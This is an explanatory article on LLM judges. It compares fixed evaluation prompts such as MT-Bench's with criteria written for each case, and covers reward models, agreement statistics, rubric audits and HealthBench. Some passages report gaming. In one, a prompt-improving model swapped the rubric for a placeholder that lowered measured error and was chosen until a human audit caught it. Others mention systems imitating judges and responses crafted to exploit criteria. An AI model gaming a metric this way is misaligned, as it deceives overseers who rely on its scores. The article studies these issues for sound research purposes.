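# LLM judges and the fixed evaluation prompt

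## How LLM judges work and what a fixed prompt is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores, compares or criticises text, usually the answers of other language models. Developers started using LLM judges because the two older ways of grading open-ended answers did not work well at scale. Human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Programs that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, such as the translation metric BLEU, cost almost nothing to run, but they are of little use for a request like "write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii", because good answers to it can have few words in common. A language model can read instructions in plain English, apply them to such an answer and give a judgement within seconds.

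Developers usually write those instructions once, as a fixed prompt. The judge receives the same text with every case, and only the request and the answers change. A fixed prompt is inexpensive, and anyone can read it. But some researchers now think it is a mistake, and that a judge should have criteria written for each case or learn from the cases it has already seen.

### Cases, contexts and verdicts

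You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define an LLM judge as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is what is being judged, and C is the context given to the judge with it, which includes instructions, criteria and sometimes a reference answer or a few worked examples. The verdict may be a score, a preference or a written critique. For a chatbot's answers, x is a *case*, meaning a request and the response or responses to it. The judge has only x, C and what it learned in training, so it cannot run a program or look up a drug dose. You et al. survey a newer family of judges that can do such things, but they still consider judges without these abilities well suited to ordinary open-ended answers.

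In this notation, a prompt is fixed when C is a constant. With case-specific criteria, C depends on x, because a person or a model reads the request and writes criteria for it before the judge starts. If the judge learns as it goes, C also depends on the earlier cases. Since x is always an input, even a judge with a constant C can treat a poem and a tax calculation differently. Given the word "helpful", a capable model will presumably look for different things in each. The disagreement is about whether to leave that adjustment to the model or write it down.

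Verdicts come in two common formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one response and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly, since n models make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 15 for six models and 190 for twenty. Pointwise scoring needs only one verdict per response, but a mark can miss a small difference between two good answers, and marks are likely to shift more than preferences when the judge model changes. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), judges that rated four responses separately on a ten-point scale often gave several of them the same mark.

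### Evaluator and reward model

LLM judges have two main uses. As an evaluator, a judge scores the answers of finished models so that people can compare the models. As a reward model, it scores the answers of a model still in training, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts that model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The same fault has different effects in the two uses. For example, a judge that overrates long answers will distort a ranking of finished models, but in training it can produce a model that writes long answers.

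The classic reward model is a different sort of machine. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction. A developer takes a language model and replaces the layers that predict the next word with a single linear layer that outputs one number, r, for a request and a response. This is a scalar reward model. Its training data are pairs of responses in which a labeller has preferred one to the other, and the training rests on the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

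P(first response beats second) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to the other depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. The higher-scoring response is preferred with a probability of about 73% if the gap is 1, and about 88% if it is 2. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible, so preferred responses come to score higher than rejected ones.

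A model built this way doesn't take instructions. Its weights encode the labellers' preferences, so a developer who wants it to stop rewarding flattery has to collect new preferences and train it again. With an LLM judge, the developer can add a sentence to the prompt instead. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) also note in *Multimodal RewardBench* that almost any generative model can serve as a judge without modification.

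A judge that can read instructions is not necessarily more accurate than one that can't. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a judge can pick the one correct response out of four. In results that Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a prompted judge, scored 79.5. The two designs have since become more alike. A generative reward model writes out criteria or reasoning before it gives a score, so a developer has to decide what instructions to give it.

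### The MT-Bench prompt

The best-known fixed prompt comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand in 2023, with ten questions in each of eight categories, including roleplay and coding. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. Newer models surpassed GPT-4 long ago, but researchers still use the wording of the pairwise prompt.

The prompt opens with the model's role, which is to "act as an impartial judge" of two AI assistants. The judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It must consider "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail", but the prompt doesn't define or weight these qualities. The judge must then compare the answers and write a short explanation before it decides. It must be as objective as possible, and the order of the answers, their length,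 and the names of the assistants must not influence the verdict. The verdict is a single letter in double square brackets, which a program can find and count: A or B for the winner, C for a tie. The question and the two answers go in three slots below the instructions, and these slots are the only parts of the prompt that change.

The list and the warnings conflict slightly, because the list treats "level of detail" as a merit while the warnings say length must not count. An answer can be detailed without padding, but the model has to make that distinction itself. The warning about order also did not stop order from affecting verdicts. On a set of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict after a swap only 65% of the time.

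This single prompt also did not work well for every question in MT-Bench. GPT-4 graded mathematics badly with it. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 found the right total when it was asked only to solve the problem. When it judged an answer of $295, however, it wrote $100 + $90 + $90 = $295 and marked the answer correct.

Zheng and colleagues therefore wrote separate prompts for mathematics and reasoning. One has the judge solve the problem before it compares the answers. Another supplies a reference answer, which GPT-4 wrote beforehand without seeing the responses. Both replace the six qualities with two, correctness and helpfulness. They were tested on ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, in 6 of 20 when it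 solved the problem first, and in 3 of 20 with the reference answer. Twenty trials is a very small sample, but a fall from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be chance. The cause is less clear, because the new prompts changed both the criteria and the procedure, and the best one also gave the judge information about the specific question. The most famous fixed prompt therefore had an exception from the start, since a reference answer belongs to only one question and so, in the notation above, makes C depend on x.

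### How the practice spread

In June 2023 the research group LMSYS ran Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added MT-Bench scores, assigned by GPT-4, to the site's public ranking, alongside the results of the human votes and a standard knowledge test.

A year later, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presented a harder successor, Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 requests and its own fixed prompt. The judge first writes its own answer, then checks both responses against it and gives one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one response to "significantly better" for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, so every tested model receives 1,000 verdicts. The MT-Bench prompt lists depth and level of detail as merits,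 while the Arena-Hard prompt lists "helpful, relevant, and concise" and defines concise as clear and not verbose. Several of the same researchers worked on both prompts. A fixed prompt therefore builds a particular view of what makes an answer good into every verdict.

Later benchmarks tended to borrow an existing prompt. *JudgeBench* (2024) kept the Arena-Hard prompt fixed and changed only the model, which is a sensible way to compare models as judges. The ranking prompt for RewardBench 2, reprinted in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), is the MT-Bench text with four assistants instead of two and no option of a tie. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had each judge both rank the responses and rate them one by one, and reported the better result, because they thought nobody had yet established how best to prompt a judge. To decide which answers in the safety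 section complied with a harmful request, they gave GPT-4o a different rubric for each type of request, rather than one prompt for everything or separate criteria for each case.

LLM judging has entered model training in more than one way. *FairJudge* (2026) lists models such as JudgeLM and PandaLM, which developers trained specifically to judge, under fixed evaluation settings. You et al. report that developers now use LLM judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning and to filter synthetic training data. Language models also often supply the preferences from which scalar reward models learn, so the wording of a judge's prompt can indirectly shape a reward model that is not given a judging prompt.

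### The charge of rigidity

*Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the practice most directly. Its baseline is a fixed prompt taken from Multimodal RewardBench, a collection of some 5,000 pairs of responses to questions about images. That prompt is the 2023 MT-Bench prompt without the option of a tie. It does not mention images, so a judge choosing between two descriptions of a photograph follows instructions written for a text-only chat.

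Jwa and colleagues call current judges "surprisingly rigid" and make two complaints. The judge applies the same prompt to every case, so the criteria can't be adapted to each one. It also evaluates each case separately, so it can't use what it worked out on one case to judge the next.

Two invented requests illustrate the complaint about criteria. One user asks for a Spanish translation of a medicine label, with nothing added. Another asks for ten names for a bakery that two retired sailors are opening. The translation should be literal and complete, because an inventive one could hurt somebody. For the bakery, a literal name such as "Sailors' Bread" is close to useless, and accuracy hardly matters. The MT-Bench prompt lists both accuracy and creativity for either request. Criteria written for the label might require that every number and unit stay unchanged and that no new advice appear.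 For the bakery, they might require that most of the names draw on the sea as well as on bread and that no pun be repeated.

The label also illustrates the complaint about isolation. Suppose the judge approves a Spanish translation that leaves the English word "once" untranslated in "take once daily". In Spanish, *once* means eleven. A human examiner who discovered this mistake would check for it on every later label, but a judge that starts afresh each time may miss it again on the next one. Jwa and colleagues propose that the judge keep revising the standing instructions from which it writes a prompt for each case. This is difficult without an answer key, because the judge has to find its own mistakes before it can learn from them.

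The complaint about criteria depends on whether writing criteria for each case improves the judge's verdicts. It may not, because the MT-Bench prompt already has the judge prefer the assistant that follows the user's instructions, and the user who wanted the label translated also wanted nothing added. A strong model hardly needs separate criteria to work out that creativity is a fault in a dosage label. If so, case-specific criteria only describe what the judge would have done anyway, and they add cost and another chance for error.

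The two complaints are also independent, since a developer can have criteria written for each case without keeping a memory of earlier ones, or keep a memory without having criteria written. A prompt that someone has tuned for weeks against labelled examples is still fixed if it then stays the same for every case.

### How to measure a judge

To find out which arrangement works better one needs measures, and the common ones are easy to confuse.

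*Accuracy* is the share of pairwise verdicts that match a reference label, with the responses shown in one order. A judge that guesses gets 50% on pairs, or 25% when it must choose among four responses. Lambert and colleagues note that older preference datasets limit accuracy to 60 to 70% because their annotators disagreed so often. Newer benchmarks use questions with checkable answers or discard the doubtful pairs. For long answers in everyday domains, Yasunaga and colleagues had three annotators compare each pair, and dropped it if all three differed or if most of them saw no difference. This filtering gives cleaner labels but leaves out the close calls, where a judge might most need help.

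*Order consistency* is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response when the order of the two is reversed. *Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs the judge gets right in both orders. Simple arithmetic relates these two measures to accuracy.

Let the judge see every pair twice, once in each order, and assume that every verdict names one of the two responses. Each pair then belongs to one of three groups. The judge is right both times, or wrong both times, or it changes its pick. If it changes its pick it has chosen each response once, so it is right exactly once. Call the shares of these groups R (right twice), W (wrong twice) and S (split), with R + W + S = 1. Then:

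- pair accuracy = R
- order consistency = R + W = 1 − S
- accuracy averaged over both orders = R + S/2

Since S equals 1 minus order consistency, it follows that

average accuracy = pair accuracy + (1 − order consistency)/2

and, since W is what remains of order consistency after R,

share wrong in both orders = order consistency − pair accuracy.

One may call the pairs in this last share *confident errors*, because the judge picks the wrong response and sticks to it.

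In an example with 100 pairs, a steady judge gets 60 right in both orders, 20 wrong in both, and 20 right in only one order. Its order consistency is 80%, its pair accuracy is 60%, and its average accuracy is 60 + 20/2 = 70%. Its confident errors are 80 − 60 = 20%. The table compares it with a judge that wavers more and a useless one that always picks whichever response comes first.

| Judge | Right twice | Split | Wrong twice | Order consistency | Pair accuracy | Average accuracy | Confident errors |
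|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60 | 20 | 20 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Wavering | 45 | 50 | 5 | 50% | 45% | 70% | 5% |
| Always picks the first | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The steady judge and the wavering judge have the same average accuracy but different faults. A swap exposes the wavering judge's inconsistency, but the steady judge makes four times as many errors that a swap doesn't reveal as the wavering judge does.

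The identity also shows that a judge's order consistency and pair accuracy can rise without the judge finding the better response more often. Suppose a new method makes the steady judge perfectly consistent by settling its 20 split pairs, ten rightly and ten wrongly. Order consistency rises to 100% and pair accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but average accuracy stays at 70% and confident errors rise from 20% to 30%.

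Real results show the same pattern. Jwa and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the fixed prompt on 1,247 pairs from a benchmark of questions about images. Order consistency was 80.1% and pair accuracy was 52.9%, so by the identity, average accuracy should be about 62.9%. They measured 62.9% in a single run with random ordering. GPT-4.1 was wrong in both orders on 340 pairs, which account for nearly three quarters of its wrong verdicts in that run.

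The identity can fail when a verdict doesn't name a response. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same pairs, the identity predicts an accuracy of 58.2%, but the measured accuracy is 47.3%, a gap much too wide to be chance. Replies in the wrong format are a likely cause. If one reply of a pair is unreadable and the other is wrong, the pair counts as inconsistent but contributes no correct verdict, so accuracy falls below the prediction. Ties also break the identity.

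Many studies have no reference label and ask only how often two raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, since even two people who guess will agree some of the time. *Chance-corrected agreement* removes that part. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater gives each verdict, and it can be high. If two raters each pass 90% of answers at random, they agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If their observed agreement is 85%, kappa is only 0.17. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two raters. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

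Correcting for chance agreement changes how one reads the most quoted result about LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Those figures exclude ties and every case in which GPT-4 changed its pick after the answers were swapped. When these cases are included as ties, agreement on the first questions falls to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. Random verdicts would agree 50% of the time in the narrower set and 33% in the fuller one. Correcting for chance with these baselines (a simplification, since a true kappa would use each rater's own frequencies) gives GPT-4 an agreement with the experts of 0.70 in the narrower set and 0.49 in the fuller one, compared with 0.62 and 0.45 among the experts. GPT-4 still agrees with the experts as well as they agree with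 each other, but the experts' own agreement is modest on the full set of votes.

High accuracy on sound labels does not guarantee a good reward. Malik and colleagues trained a language model against several scalar reward models. One that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 produced a model that averaged 54.5 on later tests of ability, while another that scored only 55.6 produced a model that averaged 60.7. The higher-scoring reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the Tulu model being trained but went through different later training. Malik and colleagues think this mismatch explains the poor result.

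## The case for one prompt for every case

Developers usually average an LLM judge's verdicts over a few hundred cases and report a single number for each model. That average is meaningful only if the judge applied the same standard to every case. If a teacher marked half the essays in a class for spelling and the other half for argument, the class average would be useless. Using a fixed prompt seems like the obvious way to keep the standard the same.

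### Comparing cases and comparing models

Suppose a developer tests two models, A and B, on two requests. The first is to convert 26 miles to kilometres, and its checklist has two easy criteria: the figure is right, and the answer includes the unit. The second is to plan a week of meals for a diabetic on dialysis, and its checklist has ten hard criteria about potassium, carbohydrate, fluids and so on. A response's score is the share of criteria it meets. The table also shows how the same two meal plans would score on a second, stricter list of ten criteria.

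| Model | Conversion (2 criteria) | Meal plan, first list | Average with first list | Meal plan, second list | Average with second list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 80% | 4 of 10 | 70% |
| B | 2 of 2 | 7 of 10 | 85% | 5 of 10 | 75% |

On the first list, model A scores 100% for the conversion and 60% for the meal plan. The gap depends on how demanding each list is, so it doesn't show that A is better at arithmetic than at meal planning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which is unrelated to the MT-Bench paper with a similar title, gives some evidence that this matters in practice. A simple predictor given only the text of a criterion, not the response, predicted the judge's output better than chance.

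Models A and B can still be compared with each other because they answered the same requests and were judged against the same lists, so a hard list is hard for both. B leads by five points on each list. But if A were judged against the first list and B against the second, A would win by 80% to 75%, even though both models' answers were unchanged.

Case-specific criteria allow a fair comparison of models if somebody writes them once and then keeps them fixed. Scores stop being comparable when a model writes new criteria for each system or each run, or when the criteria depend on the order of the cases. For example, if a judge that revises its own instructions grades all of model A's answers and then all of model B's, it grades B's answers with instructions shaped by hundreds more cases.

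The system in *Open Rubric System* (2026) writes its criteria at judging time, using a fixed set of principles and the differences between the two responses. It applies the same criteria to both responses in a pair. But if a developer compares A and B separately with a common baseline, as Arena-Hard does, the two comparisons may use different criteria.

Random changes in the criteria may do only modest damage to an average score. Suppose new criteria shift a model's score on each case with a standard deviation of 20 points, up as often as down. Over 500 independent cases, the error in the average is about 20/√500, or 0.9 points, and the error in the gap between two models is about 1.3 points. A real lead of five points would still show. But the shifts would not cancel if they went in one direction, for example because the provider updated the criteria-writing model between the two tests and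 the new version wrote stricter lists.

Frozen checklists also weight criteria poorly, even though they apply the same rule to every model. Missing one criterion lowers the score by 50 points on the conversion but only 10 on the meal plan. A third model that omitted the unit but wrote a perfect meal plan would meet 11 of the 12 criteria and average 75%, while Model A met only 8 and averages 80%.

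A fixed prompt that asks for scores from 1 to 10 doesn't obviously do better. The same prompt may produce an 8 for the conversion and an 8 for the meal plan, but nobody knows whether the judge was equally strict with both. Pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem because every win counts equally, whatever the case.

### Auditing and rerunning a judge

A fixed prompt is also easy to inspect, because anyone can read it in a minute and object to it. Few outsiders will read 500 frozen checklists, even if a developer publishes them all.

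Models that write evaluation criteria make mistakes. *RubricRAG* (2026) defines two kinds of mistake by comparing generated criteria with ones that people wrote. A *missed* criterion is one on the human list that no generated criterion covers well enough, and a *hallucinated* criterion is a generated one that matches nothing on the human list. A judge may apply a hallucinated criterion faithfully and produce a verdict that looks normal.

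*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case in which a model that was supposed to improve a judge's prompt replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could not read the judge's output, so it silently entered a 3 for every quality. Human scores happened to lie closer to 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the placeholder prompt as its best candidate. Only a human audit caught the mistake. This happened with one standing prompt, and a system that writes a prompt for every case has many more chances to fail this way.

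A fixed prompt saves model calls, but how many depends on the alternative. It needs one call per verdict, while having a model write new criteria for every verdict takes at least two. The saving is small if the criteria are written once per request and then frozen. Judging 20 models on 500 requests would then take 500 writing calls on top of the 10,000 judging calls.

Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, lists what an auditable test of an application requires, including versioned prompts, model identifiers and a stable set of test cases. Commey's experiments show why developers should retest after even a harmless-looking edit. When Commey added generic rules to the user prompt of a small model that answered questions from documents, its passes fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The prompt was for answering rather than judging, but editing a judge's prompt carries the same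 kind of risk.

A fixed prompt may not produce the same verdicts each time it is run. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge one answer each from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard requests. It judged them three times with the same prompt and model version, and at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness. GPT-4.1 mini scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, but on average 21.2% of the requests changed between win, tie and loss from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini, so the changes nearly cancelled.

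This supports using a fixed prompt to compare two models and counts against trusting any single verdict. Even a ranking can change between runs when the models are close. GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models in the three runs.

The judge has to stay fixed as well as the prompt. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that a score can change when only the judge changes. Yorke found that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed the average but changed 38.3% of outcomes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered the average by about four points. There may also be a case for fixing how the judge reads its criteria. The method in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) does this and ties each score to evidence in the text. It agreed with human scores better than other methods in most tests, and its scores changed less when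 the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria.

A drawback of publishing the standard is that the systems under test can learn to imitate the judge. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that evaluations of search systems stop being meaningful once this happens. A short prompt that never changes is easy to exploit this way, though published checklists can be exploited too.

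### Inferring what matters

These advantages matter only if the verdicts are good, so the case for a fixed prompt also depends on the judge being able to infer on its own what each request calls for.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) offers some support for using a single prompt. Eight models ranked answers to medical questions using five explicit criteria, then ranked the answers to 100 of those questions again on overall quality alone. The two sets of rankings agreed on the better of two answers in 91.5% of pairs and on the top answer 87.1% of the time. Most of the changes were among answers of similar quality. The judges also favoured their own answers under both prompts, by 1.22 places in the ranking with the criteria and 1.26 without them.

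Yorke's results are similar. Replacing Arena-Hard's criteria with a set that puts accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes, only 6.7 percentage points more than rerunning with no changes. Neither experiment shows that the verdicts were right, since a judge can make the same mistakes with and without criteria. Both also used general criteria, so they provide little evidence about what criteria written for a specific request would add.

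The argument from inference also weakens the argument from comparability. If the judge infers that a dosage label needs accuracy and a bakery name needs wit, it is applying different criteria to the two cases, and only the wording of the prompt is constant. A defender of the fixed prompt can reasonably answer that the judge follows one higher standard, which is to prefer whatever serves the user better. But frozen case-specific criteria can serve the same standard, so comparability is no reason to prefer a fixed prompt to them.

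### PReMISE: a fixed list that the judge weighs

A developer can also name the criteria in a fixed text and leave the judge to weigh them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) classes MT-Bench as holistic, because its judge gives one overall judgement, and contrasts it with analytic rubrics, which score several qualities separately. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in its main judging prompt, which lists up to a few dozen criteria but asks for a single verdict. The prompt tells the judge that "not all dimensions apply to every comparison" and that it should weigh the ones that matter for the pair being compared.

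Roy and colleagues call such a list a policy-level rubric, meaning a developer can reuse it across many requests. Their method, PReMISE, finds, audits and repairs these rubrics with the kind of preference data used to train scalar reward models.

To find criteria, a language model reads 1,000 pairs of responses and names the qualities on which they differ. The method then groups similar criteria and merges them over several rounds. On UltraFeedback, one of four preference datasets in the study, this reduced 3,151 candidates to 711, about 20 of which are in the final list.

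The audit has four parts:

- *Structure*: three models check whether each criterion is clear, consistent, limited to one quality, and possible to assess from the response.
- *Reliability*: the audit measures whether different judges agree (by Krippendorff's alpha), whether one judge repeats its verdicts, and whether rewording a criterion changes the scores.
- *Preference fit*: the audit checks how many criteria apply to a typical request and how often a judge with the list picks the preferred response.
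- *Robustness*: one model writes responses designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, such as an answer full of invented citations for a criterion about evidence. The *verified fool rate* is the share of these responses that score at least 7 out of 10 and that a separate model confirms as exploits.

The first of two repairs drops criteria that don't favour the preferred response often enough. Length, for instance, may distinguish many pairs even though the longer response is preferred in only half of them. The second repair uses seven standard edits to rewrite criteria that are easy to exploit. For example, one edit adds a clause to a criterion requiring complete, executable code, so that the score is 0 if the user didn't ask for code.

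The first repair raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%, averaged over three judges, two prompt formats and the four datasets. It looks less successful when compared with a judge that has no list. The table gives average accuracy in the format that asks directly for a verdict.

| Judge | No list | PReMISE list before repair | PReMISE list after first repair | Auto-Rubric list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
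| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.3% | 67.9% | 70.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.4% | 63.6% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

The original list made all three judges worse, and repairing it brought them back to roughly where they had started. The differences between the repaired list and no list are all under one point, which is too small to mean much. On this evidence, a strong judge gains little from even a carefully selected general list.

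Auto-Rubric is a rival method whose criteria stay close to the examples they came from. One of its UltraFeedback criteria concerns a Vigenère cipher with the keyword "KEYWORD", and another concerns converting pounds to ounces. About 3% of the list applies to a typical request in that dataset, and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same there with the list (81.9%) as without it (82.0%). The judge scored 73.4% with PReMISE's unrepaired list, more than half of which applied to a typical request. It seems able to ignore irrelevant criteria, but not ones that are relevant and misleading.

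The second repair cut the verified fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only from 0.531 to 0.519. A more aggressive version cut the rate to 29.9% and lowered alpha to 0.488. These rates are approximate. In a check of 42 responses, the verifying model flagged 22 as exploits, and a majority of three human annotators agreed on 16 of them. No list came first on every measure. Judges agreed most when using the plainest list, which had four criteria, helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance.

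### The critics' reply

Critics answer that a judge left to its own judgment may rely on whatever is easiest to notice, such as length, formatting or a confident tone. *FairJudge* similarly argues that LLM judges adapt poorly when the rules change and respond to features unrelated to meaning.

The critics' best evidence is about how judges weigh qualities in general. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. After excluding two judges with severe position bias, they found that judges who chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In one case, the remaining 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, disagreeing about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view rated the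 first more insightful.

Cao and colleagues then estimated how much weight each judge gave to each attribute. The weights were stable for any one judge but differed between judges, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who leaves the weighing to a judge therefore adopts that model's priorities, which the prompt doesn't reveal. Judges also differed in how they assessed the attributes themselves. When they chose different winners, they agreed only 66.0% of the time on which response had the more correct final answer.

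This finding is a problem for the critics too, because a rubric written for a single case also names criteria without controlling their weights. Cao and colleagues got better results by learning a fixed set of weights for each dataset from labelled examples, which raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0% and helped all 21 judges. That is still a fixed standard, but it is no longer simple, since comparing each pair on 87 attributes in two orders takes 174 calls. The right weights also varied by dataset, with longer answers tending to win in one and lose in another.

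Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how well a judge's scores on its stated criteria explain its overall verdicts on Arena-Hard. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the scores left more than 90% of the variation in verdicts unexplained. Scores on most of the criteria were also correlated above 0.93, as if the judge had formed one general impression and based every score on it. A judge that sensibly changes its weights from case to case would leave some variation unexplained, but 90% is hard to explain this way.

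The critics' evidence on length is weaker. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges and found a bias towards long answers of less than 0.011 under a single pairwise rubric. Two judges in commercial use had a position bias above 0.10, even though they repeated their verdicts almost perfectly. Criteria about content wouldn't obviously correct position bias.

### What would settle the question

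Some experiments can't distinguish the two views. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that adding a sentence against length bias left at least 97% of verdicts unchanged for each of four judges. The judges may have had little length bias to begin with, or the sentence may have failed to correct it.

A better test would use reliably labeled pairs in which the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. If a judge does as well on these pairs with a fixed prompt as with good case-specific criteria, it is inferring what matters. If it does much worse with the fixed prompt, the critics are right.

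The test would need two controls. The first is an unchanged rerun of each arrangement, since Yorke's results show how many verdicts change for no reason. The second uses criteria from an unrelated case. If those criteria raise accuracy as much as the right ones, the gain comes from the extra text or reasoning, not from knowing what the request needs.

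## The case for criteria written for each case

Supporters of case-specific criteria argue that the standard has to change with the request, because a good answer to one request can be a bad answer to another. They accept that a capable judge can infer part of that standard, but they prefer to write it down so that the judge only has to check whether a response meets it.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, make the argument with medical and scientific questions. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula multiplies his base deficit (a measure of how far the blood is from normal) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is also dangerous.

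For comparison, Gunjal and colleagues wrote a fixed list of four criteria for judging whether a response is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. A judge with that list can reject 780 mEq only if it has already learned the safer dose. Otherwise, an answer that does the arithmetic correctly and clearly recommends 780 mEq appears to meet all four criteria. If a criterion names the 150 mEq dose, the judge can compare the answer with it directly. Gunjal and colleagues argue that generic criteria "miss prompt-specific requirements and common failure modes".

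This is a better argument than the one about bakery names and medicine labels, because a strong model can probably infer that a bakery's name should have some charm, but it can't infer a fact it doesn't know. However, a criterion that states the right dose also gives the judge part of the answer. In Zheng and colleagues' study, reference answers helped GPT-4 judge mathematics without any criteria written for each question. If a judge does better with criteria that contain facts like the dose, the improvement may come from those facts rather than from the tailored standard.

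Written criteria may also help when the judge already has all the information it needs. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a vivid character sketch in fewer than two paragraphs. Two trained judges preferred a longer response that broke the limit, and one of them wrote that both responses were within it. A third judge, given a checklist that included the limit, picked the other response. The checklist repeated a limit already stated in the request, but it prompted the judge to check the length. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it shows that a judge can have an instruction in its prompt and still not apply it.

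Developers get case-specific criteria mainly by paying people to write them, prompting a model to write them, training the judge to write them, or having a model select the relevant ones from a reusable pool.

### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in May 2025, is a set of 5,000 conversations about health. The model under test writes the next reply in each one. According to a survey of rubrics by Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, or nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with positive points for things a reply should contain and negative points for faults.

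Some of the criteria are general. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which graded Google's AI Overviews on HealthBench questions, distinguishes criteria written for one conversation from 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were written for a single conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid.

*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints HealthBench's grading prompt. In a separate call for each criterion, the judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the criterion, writes a short explanation, and returns true or false. The prompt has one slot for the conversation and one for the criterion, and the rest never changes. HealthBench can therefore vary what the judge looks for without changing the instructions for how to judge.

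Those instructions settle how to read some awkward criteria. If a criterion asks for side effects "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation", a reply that mentions only cramps still meets it. If a criterion describes a fault, such as being too wordy, the judge has to return true when the fault is present, even though that counts against the model being evaluated.

A program turns the verdicts into a score for the conversation:

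score = points of all criteria met / total of the positive points available

Suppose the positive criteria are worth 20 points. A reply that earns 14 of them but loses 8 for a fault scores (14 − 8)/20, or 30%. A reply that earns 5 and has the same fault scores −15%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that the overall score is the average across conversations, with each counting equally regardless of how many criteria it has.

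Cao and colleagues found that judges weigh the same qualities differently. HealthBench partly solves this problem because physicians set the points for each criterion and a program adds them up, so the judge can only be wrong about whether a reply meets a criterion.

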